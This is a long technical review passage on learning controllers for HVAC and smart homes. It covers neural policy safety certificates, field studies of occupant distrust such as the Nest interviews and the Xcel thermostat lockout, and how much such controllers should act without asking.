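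Useful behaviour learned from a faulty sensor can become risky once the sensor is corrected. One chiller's sensor read about 1 °C higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, so the controller learned to raise that chiller's setpoint. This saved energy without breaking the limit at the pipe. But if a technician corrected the sensor, the same setpoint would make the water too warm until the networks relearned.

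The evidence about comfort is indirect, because Luo and colleagues report no survey of occupants. They infer comfort from how often the plant stayed within the managers' limits, which was about as often as under the old rules. Both trials ran between warmer and cooler seasons, and savings were smaller in hot weather and when demand was high. The results show that a neural controller can run a large cooling plant for months under close supervision, but they are weaker evidence for how one would perform in a house with no engineer watching.

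### Certifying a neural policy with Lipschitz bounds

A designer can try to prove in advance that a trained policy will keep rooms within limits, instead of checking each command. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, using a simulation of eight small houses in Morocco. They aimed to show that if every house is between 20 and 26 °C at the start of a ten-minute step, every house is still in that range at the end. Repeating the argument for each step would then cover the whole year.

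The method uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast an output can change. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

for any two inputs. If the simulation has recorded a safe result for one state, a nearby state must therefore lead to a similar result. The researchers added up the possible differences in a buffer, $r$, with four terms. Each term takes the greatest gap between a possible state and the nearest recorded one, and multiplies it by the Lipschitz constants that apply to it. For the policy's response, the gap was 0.00296, the network's constant was 8.298, and the constant for the building's reaction to new setpoints was 13.517:

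$$0.00296 \times 8.298 \times 13.517 \approx 0.332$$

This term therefore added 0.332 °C. The terms for room temperature, the other readings and outside disturbances added 0.372, 0.277 and 0.016 °C, so $r$ was 0.997 °C.

The theorem has two conditions. The buffer $r$ must be smaller than 3 °C, half the width of the comfort band, and every recorded result must lie at least $r$ inside the band, here between about 21 and 25 °C. The "safety margin" of 2.003 °C that the researchers report is 3 °C minus the buffer, and does not mean that rooms stay two degrees away from the limits.

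The theorem follows from its assumptions, but the study does not establish them:

- **The building's Lipschitz constants.** The researchers calculated a true upper bound for the neural network. For the simulated houses they used the largest rate of change found in the data, and the real maximum could be higher.
- **Coverage.** They measured how far each recorded state was from its nearest recorded neighbour. Suppose all records lay close to either 21 or 25 °C. Those distances would be tiny, yet no record would be near 23 °C. A year has 52,560 ten-minute steps, far too few to come close to every combination of the policy's 84 inputs.
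- **The recorded temperatures.** As support for the second condition, the researchers state that all temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C. The theorem requires the narrower range of about 21 to 25 °C.

The certificate also covers only one policy, which the researchers retrained with 99 per cent of the reward weight on comfort. It does not apply to the policy that saved 27.6 per cent of energy, or to the one that cut comfort violations from 46.6 to 15.4 per cent of time steps. All the work was done in simulation with fixed daily routines, so even a complete proof would not cover a real house where the occupants hold a party or the compressor breaks.

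### A temperature guarantee is not an explanation

Even if a designer proved that the living room in the example house would stay between 20 and 26 °C, an occupant who saw the heat pump running would not know why. At 15:00 on the January Tuesday, it might be running to avoid the evening price, or because the policy has learned something false about sunshine, and the guarantee would hold in both cases. The guarantee also would not help an occupant who is cold at 20 °C.

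An explanation can likewise be accurate without making anyone safer. The parameters in Indiana showed that the model was mistaken, but the 17 °C floor limited the setpoints whether or not anybody read those parameters. A designer who wants both accurate explanations and safety needs separate evidence for each, although a policy small enough to read, such as a short decision tree, makes it easier to check the limits and the reasons together.

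## Finding out why occupants distrust a learning controller

Someone who cancels the afternoon heating on the January Tuesday might think the thermostat is faulty, resent that it acts without their approval, or believe that it serves the electricity company. A designer is likely to suspect the comfort settings or the neural network instead, and a wrong guess leads to the wrong remedy. Designers may not get many chances to find the right one. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) reports that a few calls from unhappy occupants can end a project in a commercial building, however large the promised savings.

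Field studies of distrust in deep reinforcement-learning controllers are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from studies of learning thermostats, automated blinds and windows, and energy companies' remote control of heating and cooling.

### What an override can mean

Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, reviewed 541 studies and found that each discipline explains the same override differently. A control engineer may see a prediction error, and a comfort researcher may see discomfort. Other researchers might see an attempt to repair automation the occupant does not understand, a household disagreement, or an attempt to keep the bill down. Several of these explanations can be true at once. A log shows what changed and when, but to find the cause, a researcher also needs the indoor conditions at that moment, the building's response,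 the basis for the controller's action and the occupants' own accounts.

*Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports such accounts from 20 US households. Participants received a short survey on their phones after they adjusted the thermostat and at random times. Of the 220 motives they gave, 118 were reactions to feeling too hot or too cold, but 47 per cent of the answers were at least partly about something else. Nineteen involved another person, and only 18 described a routine. In 14 cases, the researchers could not identify a motive even from the person's own words. The answers also covered windows, clothing and fans, so these figures do not apply directly to thermostat overrides.

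Indoor temperature helps to narrow down the cause of an override. Suppose that half of all overrides are about temperature, and that the room is within the person's usual comfort range in 30 per cent of those cases and 80 per cent of the others. When the room is within that range, the probability that an override was about temperature falls from 50 per cent to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or about 27 per cent. The log still does not show which of the other causes was responsible.

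Questionnaires alone are not enough either, because they can miss differences that show up in what people do. In *User interaction with smart glazing*, de la Barra, Luna-Navarro and colleagues (2025) put 30 volunteers in a small test office with a window that changed automatically between dark and clear. People rated the conditions much the same whether the change took one second or ten, but they overrode the fast changes more often.

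### Telling opacity from other causes

The table lists six causes of distrust, with remarks an occupant might make about a controller that heats the house at 15:00. Different causes can prompt similar remarks, so the remarks are only a starting point for an interview.

| Cause | Sign in the logs | What the occupant might say | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Overrides follow unusual actions in comfortable rooms; corrections contradict each other | "Why is it heating an empty house?" | Show the reason for the action |
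| Plain error | The readings or commands do not match what happened | "It was on all day while we were away." | Repair the fault and tell the occupants |
| Discomfort | Corrections mostly go one way and increase with the temperature error | "The bedroom gets too warm." | Change the setpoint, comfort weight or sensor position |
| Loss of control | Repeated attempts to change a locked or quickly reversed setting | "I turn it off and it comes back on." | Provide an override that works and lasts |
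| Privacy | Occupants withdraw location access or cover a sensor | "How does it know when I come home?" | Collect less data and let people refuse |
| Suspected divided loyalty | People leave the scheme or override even mild actions at peak times | "This is for the power company." | Disclose who benefits, share the savings and allow refusal |

The first step is to check for faults, because explaining the controller's logic does not fix a broken sensor or a software bug. Green Building Advisor's *Nest Glitch Leaves Some Homeowners Cold* describes a software update that caused some Nest thermostats to malfunction two weeks later, in some cases turning off the heating in the middle of the night.

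If the equipment is working, an interviewer can ask what the occupant thinks the controller was doing, and only then give the real reason. Opacity is the likely cause of the distrust if the occupant could not explain the action or explained it wrongly, and stops objecting after hearing the reason. If the occupant already understood the action, or still objects after the explanation, the main cause is probably something else. Occupants may agree out of politeness, so it helps to check whether they also override the controller less often afterwards.

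*Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving* reports an experiment with a simulated window, in which people corrected the blinds less often when an interface showed the system's status and what it was about to do. This provides some support for the test, since it suggests that some of the corrections people made without the interface were responses to opacity. The test is harder to carry out with a deep policy, because the interviewer may not know the real reason for the controller's action either.

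### The Nest interviews of 2012

The first Nest thermostat went on sale in the United States in October 2011 for $249, when a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Its Auto-Schedule feature built a schedule from the owner's temperature changes in about a week. Its Auto-Away feature switched to an energy-saving temperature after about two hours without movement near the device.

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 participants in 19 households between February and September 2012. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. Most participants were satisfied with the Nest thermostat, largely because of its design and phone control, but they had more trouble with its learning.

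One man said in February that his thermostat worked well, but by August he was considering removing it. When his pregnant daughter visited, the family had turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The thermostat then treated this as a routine. He complained that he could not train it to make different assumptions and felt he had lost control.

Another owner was working at home when Auto-Away treated the house as empty, and the room became uncomfortably warm, at about 80 °F (27 °C). He turned the feature off but was not sure this would solve the problem, so he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted disabling Auto-Away but left it off because he expected it to make the same mistake again.

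A third owner adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, and ended up with a chaotic schedule. He erased it and limited himself to three changes a day. Later he deleted some temporary changes the thermostat had stored, and it seemed to stop learning. After nine months, he was entering the schedule by hand. He did not know what had happened but said it was "probably my fault".

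Other participants had better experiences. Yang and Newman write that more than half found the thermostat remembered their settings "well enough". They name nine such people and eight who thought the learning worked poorly, so "more than half" is true of those 17 but not of all 23 participants. Many of the satisfied users kept regular hours or steady temperatures. People in both groups had to correct the learned schedule, but they generally left the learning on unless it drastically changed their settings.

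The sample was far from typical. In 18 of the 19 households, the person mainly in charge of the thermostat was a man. Participants tended to be affluent and technically skilled, and the researchers found some of them through their public posts about the Nest. Such people may be unusually patient with a new device. They are also better equipped than most to work out what it is doing, so their confusion suggests that other owners would struggle too. Other household members often used the Nest like an ordinary thermostat, and the study provides much less information about them.

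### From a hidden inference to a disabled feature

The interviews suggest how opacity can turn a small mistake into lasting distrust:

1. The controller draws a conclusion that the occupant cannot see, such as that nobody is home.
2. The occupant sees only the result and forms a theory about the cause.
3. The occupant acts on that theory. If it is wrong, the correction does nothing or makes matters worse.
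4. After further surprises, the occupant disables the feature or takes over its work, and loses whatever benefit it provided.

No single household shows all four steps in this order. The man who walked past the sensor had already turned the feature off, so his walks could not have corrected it. The second and third steps are clearer in a household where Auto-Away had at first switched on while people were at home. They pressed the device each time to show that they were there. When Auto-Away later switched on too rarely, one of them concluded that they had mistrained it by pressing too often. Months later, he decided that the thermostat was in a poor position to detect movement. Until then, he had no reason to consider moving it.

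The same process could do more damage if the controller trains on overrides, such as the occupant's mistaken cancellation of the 15:00 heating. If the controller then learns to heat later, the evening becomes colder or more expensive, and the occupant has another reason to distrust the controller.

The study cannot show how often this happens. Nest had not disclosed its algorithm, so Yang and Newman could not check most of the owners' theories. Deleting stored changes, for example, may in fact have stopped the third owner's thermostat from learning. The researchers also did not compare the Nest with a version that explained its settings. The Nest was not known to use deep reinforcement learning, but the study is relevant to controllers that do, because the process requires only that a controller make hidden inferences from people's behaviour.

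### Why more data would not reveal intent

The Nest's schedule learning used only the owner's temperature changes. Yang and Newman note that it could also have used occupancy, humidity or the presence of guests, but they argue that extra sensors would not have solved the underlying problem. Two intentions can produce the same behaviour. Let $A$ be "we now prefer a cooler house", $B$ be "we have a guest who does" and $x$ be all the records so far. Bayes' rule gives

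$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

During the daughter's visit, the family would have turned the temperature down each day whichever intention it had. If the records are equally likely under both intentions, the last fraction is 1, and the controller's initial belief does not change, however many days it observes. The records would differ only once she leaves, and by then the thermostat has learned the wrong routine.

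Another sensor helps only if it measures something that differs between the two cases. A camera or phone signal might reveal a guest, but not that the family had changed the temperature for her or when she would go home. Under Google's current rule for older Nest models, an owner must repeat a change on more than one day before the thermostat learns it. This filters out a single odd evening but not a week-long visit. Some situations are also too rare to form a pattern. The family knew the change was temporary and could have said so in seconds, which is why Yang and Newman propose letting people mark a change as an exception.

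### Trust that nobody checked

Opacity can also produce too much trust. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, returned to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after they had installed the Nest. Many participants could not remember when they had last looked at their schedule or energy history. When the researchers asked them to look, people in four of the households found that the thermostat was not doing what they had thought.

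One of them, the man who had walked past the sensor, had been using an "away" setting that cooled his empty house to 80 °F (27 °C) instead of his usual 85 °F (29 °C). Another participant had not checked anything for about a year but said, "I just have faith in it." Asked why, he said it was computerised, looked fancy and lit up when someone put a hand near it.

A log without overrides would have made these households look like successes. Their trust in the thermostat was unjustified, and the waste might have continued if the researchers had not called.

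A recent British trial also found that people can be content with control they do not notice. From January to April 2025, the energy supplier OVO and Nesta, an innovation charity, remotely controlled heat pumps in 58 homes. They raised the setpoint by 1 °C before the late-afternoon peak and lowered it to 1 °C below the usual level during the peak. According to Nesta, 88 per cent of the weekly survey responses were satisfied and 5 per cent dissatisfied, and in 60 per cent the person had not noticed a difference. OVO's *‘Set and forget’ eases grid strain and keeps consumers cosy, study shows* (2025) says that most households were unaware of the control, but the percentages count responses, not households, and OVO sells the associated tariff. The trial is still good evidence that hidden control need not cause distrust when its effects are mild. It does not show how the participants would have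 reacted to an action they noticed and could not explain.

### Discomfort or loss of control

Overrides that increase as conditions get worse can be a sign of discomfort. pv magazine's *Field trial shows third-party control of residential heat pumps can provide grid flexibility* (2025) describes 22 events lasting from 30 minutes to two hours, which participants could cancel on a web page. Participants asked to cancel in 1.1 per cent of possible cases overall and in 4.4 per cent during two-hour events. They had the same right to cancel short and long events, so the increase suggests discomfort, although they also had more time to notice a long event. Participants made override requests at a rate of 0.7 per cent even on days without an event, so an override is not always a response to something the controller did.

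Complaints about comfort can also come from a loss of control. *Our Inherent Desire for Control* compared a prototype office room where people could operate the window and shading themselves with one where everything was automatic. Occupants were more satisfied with manual control, and having less control made them more conscious of their surroundings. A person in the automatic room might therefore complain about a draught that would not have bothered them if they could have closed the window. Adjusting the temperature would not remove the cause.

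*Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades* only seems to contradict this. Occupants in the study were more satisfied with automated blinds than with manual ones, but they could override the automated blinds. They also reported more moments of discomfort with the automated blinds, mainly from a lack of daylight or view, so the number of discomfort reports is a poor measure of whether people accept a controller.

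### The Colorado thermostat lockout

Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that on 30 August 2022 the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers in Colorado for hours, so they could not adjust their air conditioning. The customers had joined a scheme that gave Xcel some control over their cooling in return for $100 on enrolling and $25 a year. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) notes that customers could normally override the restrictions, but not in an energy emergency. Some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C).

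One customer, Tony Talarico, found his thermostat locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), with an on-screen message citing an "energy emergency". He did not think it was a real emergency, and objected to being unable to control the thermostat in his own house. A fuller explanation, such as the power-plant outage and heavy demand that Xcel later described, might have reduced his doubts, but it would not have given him back control. According to Xcel, this was the first time in the scheme's six years that customers could not override the thermostat.

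Other customers were angry for different reasons. A follow-up by Denver7 quotes a man who said he had never joined the scheme and had received no notice. It also describes a woman in Greeley who paid $99 for a repair visit when her house reached 80 °F (27 °C), and learned that nothing was wrong with her air conditioner. She was not in the thermostat scheme, but ten years earlier she had joined another that let Xcel switch the air conditioner on and off. The days in the report do not match, so Xcel may not have caused the problem. Her mistake still came from opacity, because she could not tell remote control from a fault.

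The lockout did not involve any learning. It shows that a single event can cause several kinds of distrust, so a designer should not look for one explanation that fits every complaint. Participation figures cannot replace asking occupants why they distrust a controller. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of the year, but does not give the number who left after the lockout.

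### Privacy and divided loyalty

A controller's accurate predictions can make people uneasy. If it heats the house shortly before an unplanned early return, the occupant may wonder how it predicted this. For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who worked on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They report that learning a household's habits can feel like surveillance, and that people may reject a system that works correctly. This evidence about occupants is second-hand, but product teams do see complaints from many homes.

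Privacy concerns are easy to confuse with opacity because both lead occupants to ask how the controller got its information. An occupant who wanted to understand the controller is satisfied to learn that it uses their phone's location, but one concerned about privacy may switch off location access, which the controller's log could record as a technical fault. Better predictions do not reassure the second occupant and might make them more uneasy.

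In rented homes, the data may also go to the landlord. Flagship Housing (2026), a British landlord, tells tenants that its Switchee thermostats share temperature and humidity readings with it "in the background". It says this helps it find damp, mould and homes that lose heat quickly. A tenant might welcome the repairs but worry that the landlord will use the same readings to blame them for the damp. The landlord would have to limit what it can see and do with the data to address that worry, because explaining the heating schedule would not be enough.

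The utility Xcel Energy (2019) told regulators in South Dakota that it would track when customers opted out of its thermostat events, and that it could modify participation if they abused the option. The company also says in its Minnesota programme terms that thermostat makers may share anonymised usage data with it. Customers who know that the company counts their overrides may put up with discomfort to protect their payments, which would make the absence of overrides even weaker evidence that they are comfortable.

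Suspicion of this kind can exist before anyone has installed a controller. The British consumer organisation Which? found that homeowners resisted the idea of an outside provider controlling their heating. They saw it as a loss of control over their own homes, and worried about price rises and profiteering middlemen.

Occupants may reject a temperature change because it makes them uncomfortable or because they suspect the controller also serves someone else's interests. A designer can tell which by comparing two equally small changes, one that lowers the household's own bill and one that helps only the grid. If people accept the first and cancel the second, temperature is not the problem. Their suspicion may also be correct. If the controller lets the living room cool at 17:00 to relieve the grid and the household gains nothing, an honest explanation will confirm the suspicion. The occupants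 would then need a share of the savings or the right to refuse.

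## Choosing how much the controller does without asking

A right to refuse is little use if occupants learn about an action only after the controller has taken it. A designer must therefore decide which actions need an occupant's consent and which the controller can take on its own, with or without telling anyone.

### From suggestion to silent action

On the January Tuesday, a controller that only makes suggestions might send a message at 14:45 saying that heating now would be cheaper than heating at 17:00, but it would leave the heat pump alone. A controller that asks first starts the heat pump once someone taps "yes". A controller that acts with an easy override starts the heat pump, notifies the occupants and lets any of them cancel. A silent controller starts it without notifying anyone.

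Whether a controller notifies occupants is separate from whether they can override it. Mozer's house acted without notice, but its light switches always worked. Xcel's customers in Colorado received an on-screen message but could not change anything.

A simple comparison of costs helps with the choice. If $p$ is the chance that the occupant does not want the action, $c_w$ the cost of an unwanted action and $c_q$ the cost of answering a question, asking is worthwhile when

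$$p\,c_w > c_q$$

If answering a question takes five seconds and switching off an unwanted lamp takes two, asking about the lamp takes longer than correcting the mistake, even if the controller is always wrong. If the household would spend five minutes to avoid an hour of unwanted heating, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1.7 per cent. But a controller that decides every 15 minutes would then ask 96 questions a day, which take eight minutes to answer. It makes more sense to ask about the plan for the day or the season.

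| Action | How visible | How often | Undoing a mistake | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on entry | Immediately | Many times a day | Seconds | Act silently, with a working switch |
| Moving a blind | Immediately, and often noisy | Several times on a cloudy day | About a minute | Agree on a rule once, then act with brief notice and an override |
| Heating before an arrival | Hardly, in an empty house | Once or twice a day | Hours | Act within agreed limits, notify and allow cancellation |
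| Changing the heating schedule | Slowly, if at all | A few times a year | Days or weeks | Suggest or ask first |

How much the controller should do without asking also depends on the room. Turning on a lamp beside a sleeping baby at 03:00 is a serious mistake, even though turning it off takes two seconds.

### The case for silent automation

Mozer argued that a house like his needed no interface beyond ordinary switches, because its errors were trivial to correct. The argument is strong for lighting. If someone enters rooms 20 times a day, answering a five-second question each time takes about ten hours a year. If the controller instead acts without asking and is wrong on one entry in ten, the same person spends about 24 minutes a year correcting it at the switch, at two seconds per correction. Guests who have never seen the app can also use the switch.

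Letting the controller act without asking can be useful for heating too. Hourly price changes have little effect if nobody responds to them, and few people want to watch prices all day. Georgia Tech (2024) describes a study of more than 2,100 ecobee thermostat owners around Toronto, who shared their data during the 2019 launch of a set of new features. They had opted once to let the thermostat precool or preheat their homes automatically, so it did not need to ask again each afternoon. The mostly satisfied survey responses in the OVO heat-pump trial also suggest that acting without asking can be useful.

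### Why switches are not enough

Mozer's argument assumes that someone notices the error, but people often don't notice errors in heating. In four of the ten households that kept diaries for Yang and Newman, the Nest thermostat wasted energy because its Auto-Away feature failed to switch on while people were out. One woman found that the feature had not worked for several days during the hottest week, and the air conditioning had run needlessly with nobody at home to correct it.

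Many of these owners also wanted to know what the thermostat had inferred about them. One wondered whether it had finished learning, and whether it could predict his return or only react to it. He found no answer in the instructions, and wrote in his diary that they "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)". He concluded that entering the schedule by hand was easier. Another owner, who lived with two other people, wanted to know how the thermostat handled adjustments from all three.

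Mozer reached a similar conclusion after living in the Adaptive House. As Yang and Newman summarise it, such a house needs to teach its occupants how it works so that they can respond sensibly when part of it fails. This fits his view of switches, because a switch is enough to correct a lamp but does not help someone recognise that a motion sensor has failed.

For *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, Chiang, Chang and colleagues (2020) asked 20 people in Taiwan to act out scenes in a mock living room while a researcher secretly operated the appliances. Participants generally disliked it when the system acted silently, and some found it frightening. Most wanted the system to act without asking when it was confident and to ask when it was not. They also wanted it to ask when a mistake would be dangerous or tedious to undo. They forgave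 mistakes only when the system's confidence had been low.

The participants were between 20 and 33 years old, and each enacted only 12 scenes. People may welcome messages about a lamp at first but find them irritating after many evenings, so the study probably overstates how much notice people want from lights in everyday use.

### An experiment in a simulated home

Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, compared levels of automation directly. Online participants moved around a simulated living room in 3D, carried out simple tasks such as turning on a lamp, and then rated their trust in the home and their acceptance of it. The home followed one of four designs:

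- **Manual:** it only carried out commands.
- **Notices:** it gave information or suggestions, such as a warning about high energy use.
- **Asking first:** it proposed an action and waited for a yes or no.
- **Silent:** it acted without notice, and the participant could not stop it.

The researchers also varied how often the home intervened and how strongly it conflicted with the participant. In a strong conflict, the participant turned on the lights and the home turned them off again to save energy. The combinations made 16 conditions.

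The study collected 324 responses, but the analysis covers only 128, or about eight per condition. The researchers removed the rest for reasons such as implausibly fast or contradictory answers. They report no effect sizes, but these follow from the published test statistics. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for, once the variation due to the other factors is set aside:

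$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F\,df_1}{F\,df_1 + df_2}$$

The effect of automation level on trust was $F(3, 112) = 5.95$, which gives a partial eta squared of 17.85 / 129.85, or 0.14.

| Factor | Effect on trust | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Conflict | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Frequency | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.001 (not significant) |
| Level combined with conflict | 0.16 | 0.07 |
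| Level combined with frequency | not significant | 0.07 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. The abstract states that frequency affected trust, but the analysis does not support this. Halvachi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have noticed the difference between the two frequencies.

| Design | Mean trust | Mean acceptance |
|---|---|---|
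| Manual | 6.71 | 3.93 |
| Notices | 5.12 | 3.75 |
| Asking first | 6.35 | 4.43 |
| Silent | 5.83 | 3.89 |

The home that asked before acting had the highest acceptance, but its advantage in trust over the home that acted silently was not statistically significant, whether conflict was high or low. People trusted the silent home about as much as the manual one when conflict was low, but significantly less when it was high. Even then, they still trusted the home that asked first.

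Users trusted the system least when it only gave notices. In one version, a warning about energy use appeared every 30 seconds, so the result may be due more to the frequency of the warnings than to suggestions in general.

The experiment is also a poor test of Mozer's position, because nobody could overrule the silent home. No condition let the home act while leaving the occupant a working override, which is the design most builders of controllers would consider first. The effect sizes are rough estimates, with only eight people per condition, most of them young men.

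### SmartThermo: obeying a change or only learning from it

When an occupant turns the heating up, a learning thermostat can simply obey, treat the change as evidence about preferences, or do both. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, tested these options in 30 British homes over four weeks in early 2015. Electricity prices in the trial changed every half hour, between 5 and 35 pence. Each household received a £100 budget, paid for its heating from it and kept what was left. Ten households used each design:

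- **Manual:** users set sliders for the temperature they wanted at each price level.
- **Direct learning:** pressing "+" or "−" updated a model of how the preferred temperature fell as the price rose, and the thermostat then heated to the model's temperature.
- **Indirect learning:** the thermostat heated to the temperature the user had entered for an hour, with a countdown on the screen. It also updated the model, which took over when the hour ended.

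Under direct learning, the thermostat could seem to ignore users, because the model treated each press as uncertain evidence and one press often changed nothing. As a simplified example, suppose the model averages all requests, and nine earlier ones were for 20 °C. A request for 21 °C raises the average only to 20.1 °C, which a thermostat with half-degree steps still shows as 20. It takes four such requests to reach 20.3 °C, which rounds to 20.5. One user counted four presses for a half-degree change.

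| Average per household | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature changes on the home page | 36.7 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Uses of the one-hour boost | 17.5 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Spent on heating | £55 | £55 | £30 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and homes varied widely. The study also cannot show which design people prefer, because each household used only one. Users of all three were generally content to let the thermostat respond to prices. The only two complaints about learned temperatures came from direct-learning households. One woman came home to a house that was much too hot, and another wanted the thermostat to let her decide more often. This is only weak evidence in favour of obeying first.

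Indirect learning applied users' settings immediately, but its users more often misunderstood what the thermostat was learning, and thought it matched temperatures to times of day instead of prices. Most also believed that it returned to their previous setting after an hour. Two computer-science doctoral students with this design understood their thermostat less accurately than an antiques dealer with direct learning, who had watched the model respond to each press. A controller that applies settings immediately therefore needs to show users separately what it has learned.

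### ThermoCoach: suggesting a schedule

ThermoCoach asked for consent only when it proposed a new schedule. It used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to estimate when a home was usually occupied. After about six weeks, it emailed the household four options: the current schedule and three that saved progressively more energy by letting the empty house warm up in summer. The new options came with estimated savings of 5, 7 and 10 per cent and short descriptions of their effects on comfort. Occupants could activate a schedule with one click or edit it first.

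Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, describe a 12-week trial in the summer of 2014 in which every home received a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, another used its automatic scheduling and Auto-Away, and the third programmed it by hand with suggestions from ThermoCoach. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7 per cent more energy than the manual group and 12.4 per cent more than the automatic group. Pisharoty (2014), in *ThermoCoach*, reports similar results for cost in 39 homes. Compared with programmable thermostats, ThermoCoach reduced costs by 5 per cent and Nest's schedules raised them by 7 per cent.

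Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a suggestion. Across all three groups, 15 of the interviewed homes had started with a constant temperature. All six of those in the ThermoCoach group added an energy-saving period, and none of the other nine did. If the emailed suggestions had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 5,005 chance that the six homes that changed were all in the ThermoCoach group, so the suggestions very probably changed people's schedules.

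The energy savings may not have come from asking users. ThermoCoach used occupancy data to propose more energy-efficient schedules, whereas Nest's scheduling copied people's temperature changes, including wasteful ones. A fairer test would be to apply ThermoCoach's schedules automatically in some homes and suggest them in others.

Households refused some schedules that would have been wrong to apply automatically. Some families needed a cool bedroom to sleep, and one woman kept rabbits that could not have tolerated 87 °F (31 °C) in the daytime. The sensors could not detect either need. Two homes accepted a schedule that turned out too warm, one for a fish tank and the other for a returning occupant, and the households corrected the settings themselves. But suggestions only work if people read them. One participant did not remember receiving the email, and another said she was too busy.

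A later system, which Huang, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Reef*, describe, extends the approach to suggesting setpoints as well as schedules.

### Working out an override rule

An override rule determines how long a manual change lasts and whether the controller learns from it. It must also cover exceptions and disagreements. Suppose Anna and Ben live in the example house, and the controller has learned to keep the living room at 20 °C on weekday evenings. On Tuesday at 18:30, Anna raises it to 22 °C because her father is visiting and feels cold. He leaves at 22:00, and there is no guest on Wednesday.

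As a stand-in for retraining a policy, let each override move the learned temperature three-tenths of the way towards the requested one:

| Rule | Tuesday evening | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts one hour, every change trains | Anna has to repeat the change at 19:30, 20:30 and 21:30 | Evening at 21.5 °C |
| Lasts until bedtime, trains | One change covers the visit | Evening at 20.6 °C |
| Lasts until bedtime, Anna marks it "just tonight" | One change covers the visit | Evening at 20 °C |
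| Lasts until cancelled, does not train | One change covers the visit | Empty house stays at 22 °C all day |
| Lasts until bedtime, Ben lowers it to 20 °C at 20:30, both changes train | The father is cold again | Evening at 20.4 °C |

Because overrides expire after an hour, Anna has to make the same request four times, and the controller counts it four times. Short overrides therefore distort training as well as annoying people. But an override with no end time can waste energy. If the house loses 0.2 kW for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors, holding 22 °C instead of 17 °C from 08:30 to 17:00 takes up to 8.5 kWh of extra heat, or about €0.57 of electricity with an efficient heat pump.

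A better end point for an override is the next natural break in the day. For heating, that is when the household goes to bed or leaves. A lighting override can last until the room is empty, so that the lamp does not come back on halfway through a film. An override of the blinds can reasonably last until the end of the day. The display should always show when the override ends.

If the controller never trains on overrides, it won't learn from the father's visit, but it also won't adapt if Anna herself is cold every evening. With training, the temperature on her own evenings would reach 21.3 °C after three corrections. As a compromise, the controller can obey each change immediately but, like older Nest models, learn it only after it has recurred, for instance on three evenings. It can then ask whether to make the change routine. This keeps questions rare and reserves them for changes where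 a mistake would last longest. A week-long visit would still trigger the question, but Anna could answer no.

Yang and Newman use the term "exception flagging" for marking a change as one-off. They point out that people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional, and that it is unclear when to ask them afterwards. SmartThermo's boost button worked as a flag because it heated the house for an hour without training the model. Some people used it as intended, on unusually cold mornings. Others pressed it whenever electricity was cheap, which was a regular preference the model was supposed to learn. A button's label should therefore state its effect on learning, for example "just tonight" or "from now on". If the occupant chooses neither, it is safer to treat the change as temporary, because the controller can still ask later.

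When Ben turns the temperature down again, the simplest way to settle the disagreement is to let the latest change prevail within the safety limits. This is easy to understand because it works like an ordinary dial. But it favours whoever is most persistent, and training the controller on both changes gives a setting of 20.4 °C, which neither person asked for. Opposing changes on the same evening are better evidence of a disagreement than of a preference, so the controller should leave them out of training and show both people what happened.

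Some households prefer to give one person authority. One Nest owner entered the schedule by hand because he did not want the thermostat to learn from relatives who, in his view, set the temperature too high or too low. This arrangement leaves occupants who disagree without a say. Software can enforce it only by identifying who made each change, which requires more personal data.

Researchers have tried parts of this rule separately, but the effect of the whole rule on comfort and trust is unknown. The rule also needs a way to handle people who override a schedule without realising that the schedule is the problem. One ThermoCoach participant, Liz, accepted a suggested schedule and later kept turning the thermostat down whenever it showed 83 °F (28 °C). She learned only in the final interview that this temperature was part of the schedule she had activated. She proposed that the system send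 a new suggestion when someone consistently overrides the old one.

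## Making the learned policy inspectable

Liz could have found out why her house was warm by opening the schedule, which lists a temperature for each time. An engineer who opens a deep policy finds thousands of weights instead. Engineers can either keep the network and describe its behaviour with a separate method (a post hoc explanation), or replace it with an interpretable policy, such as a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings to choose a setpoint.

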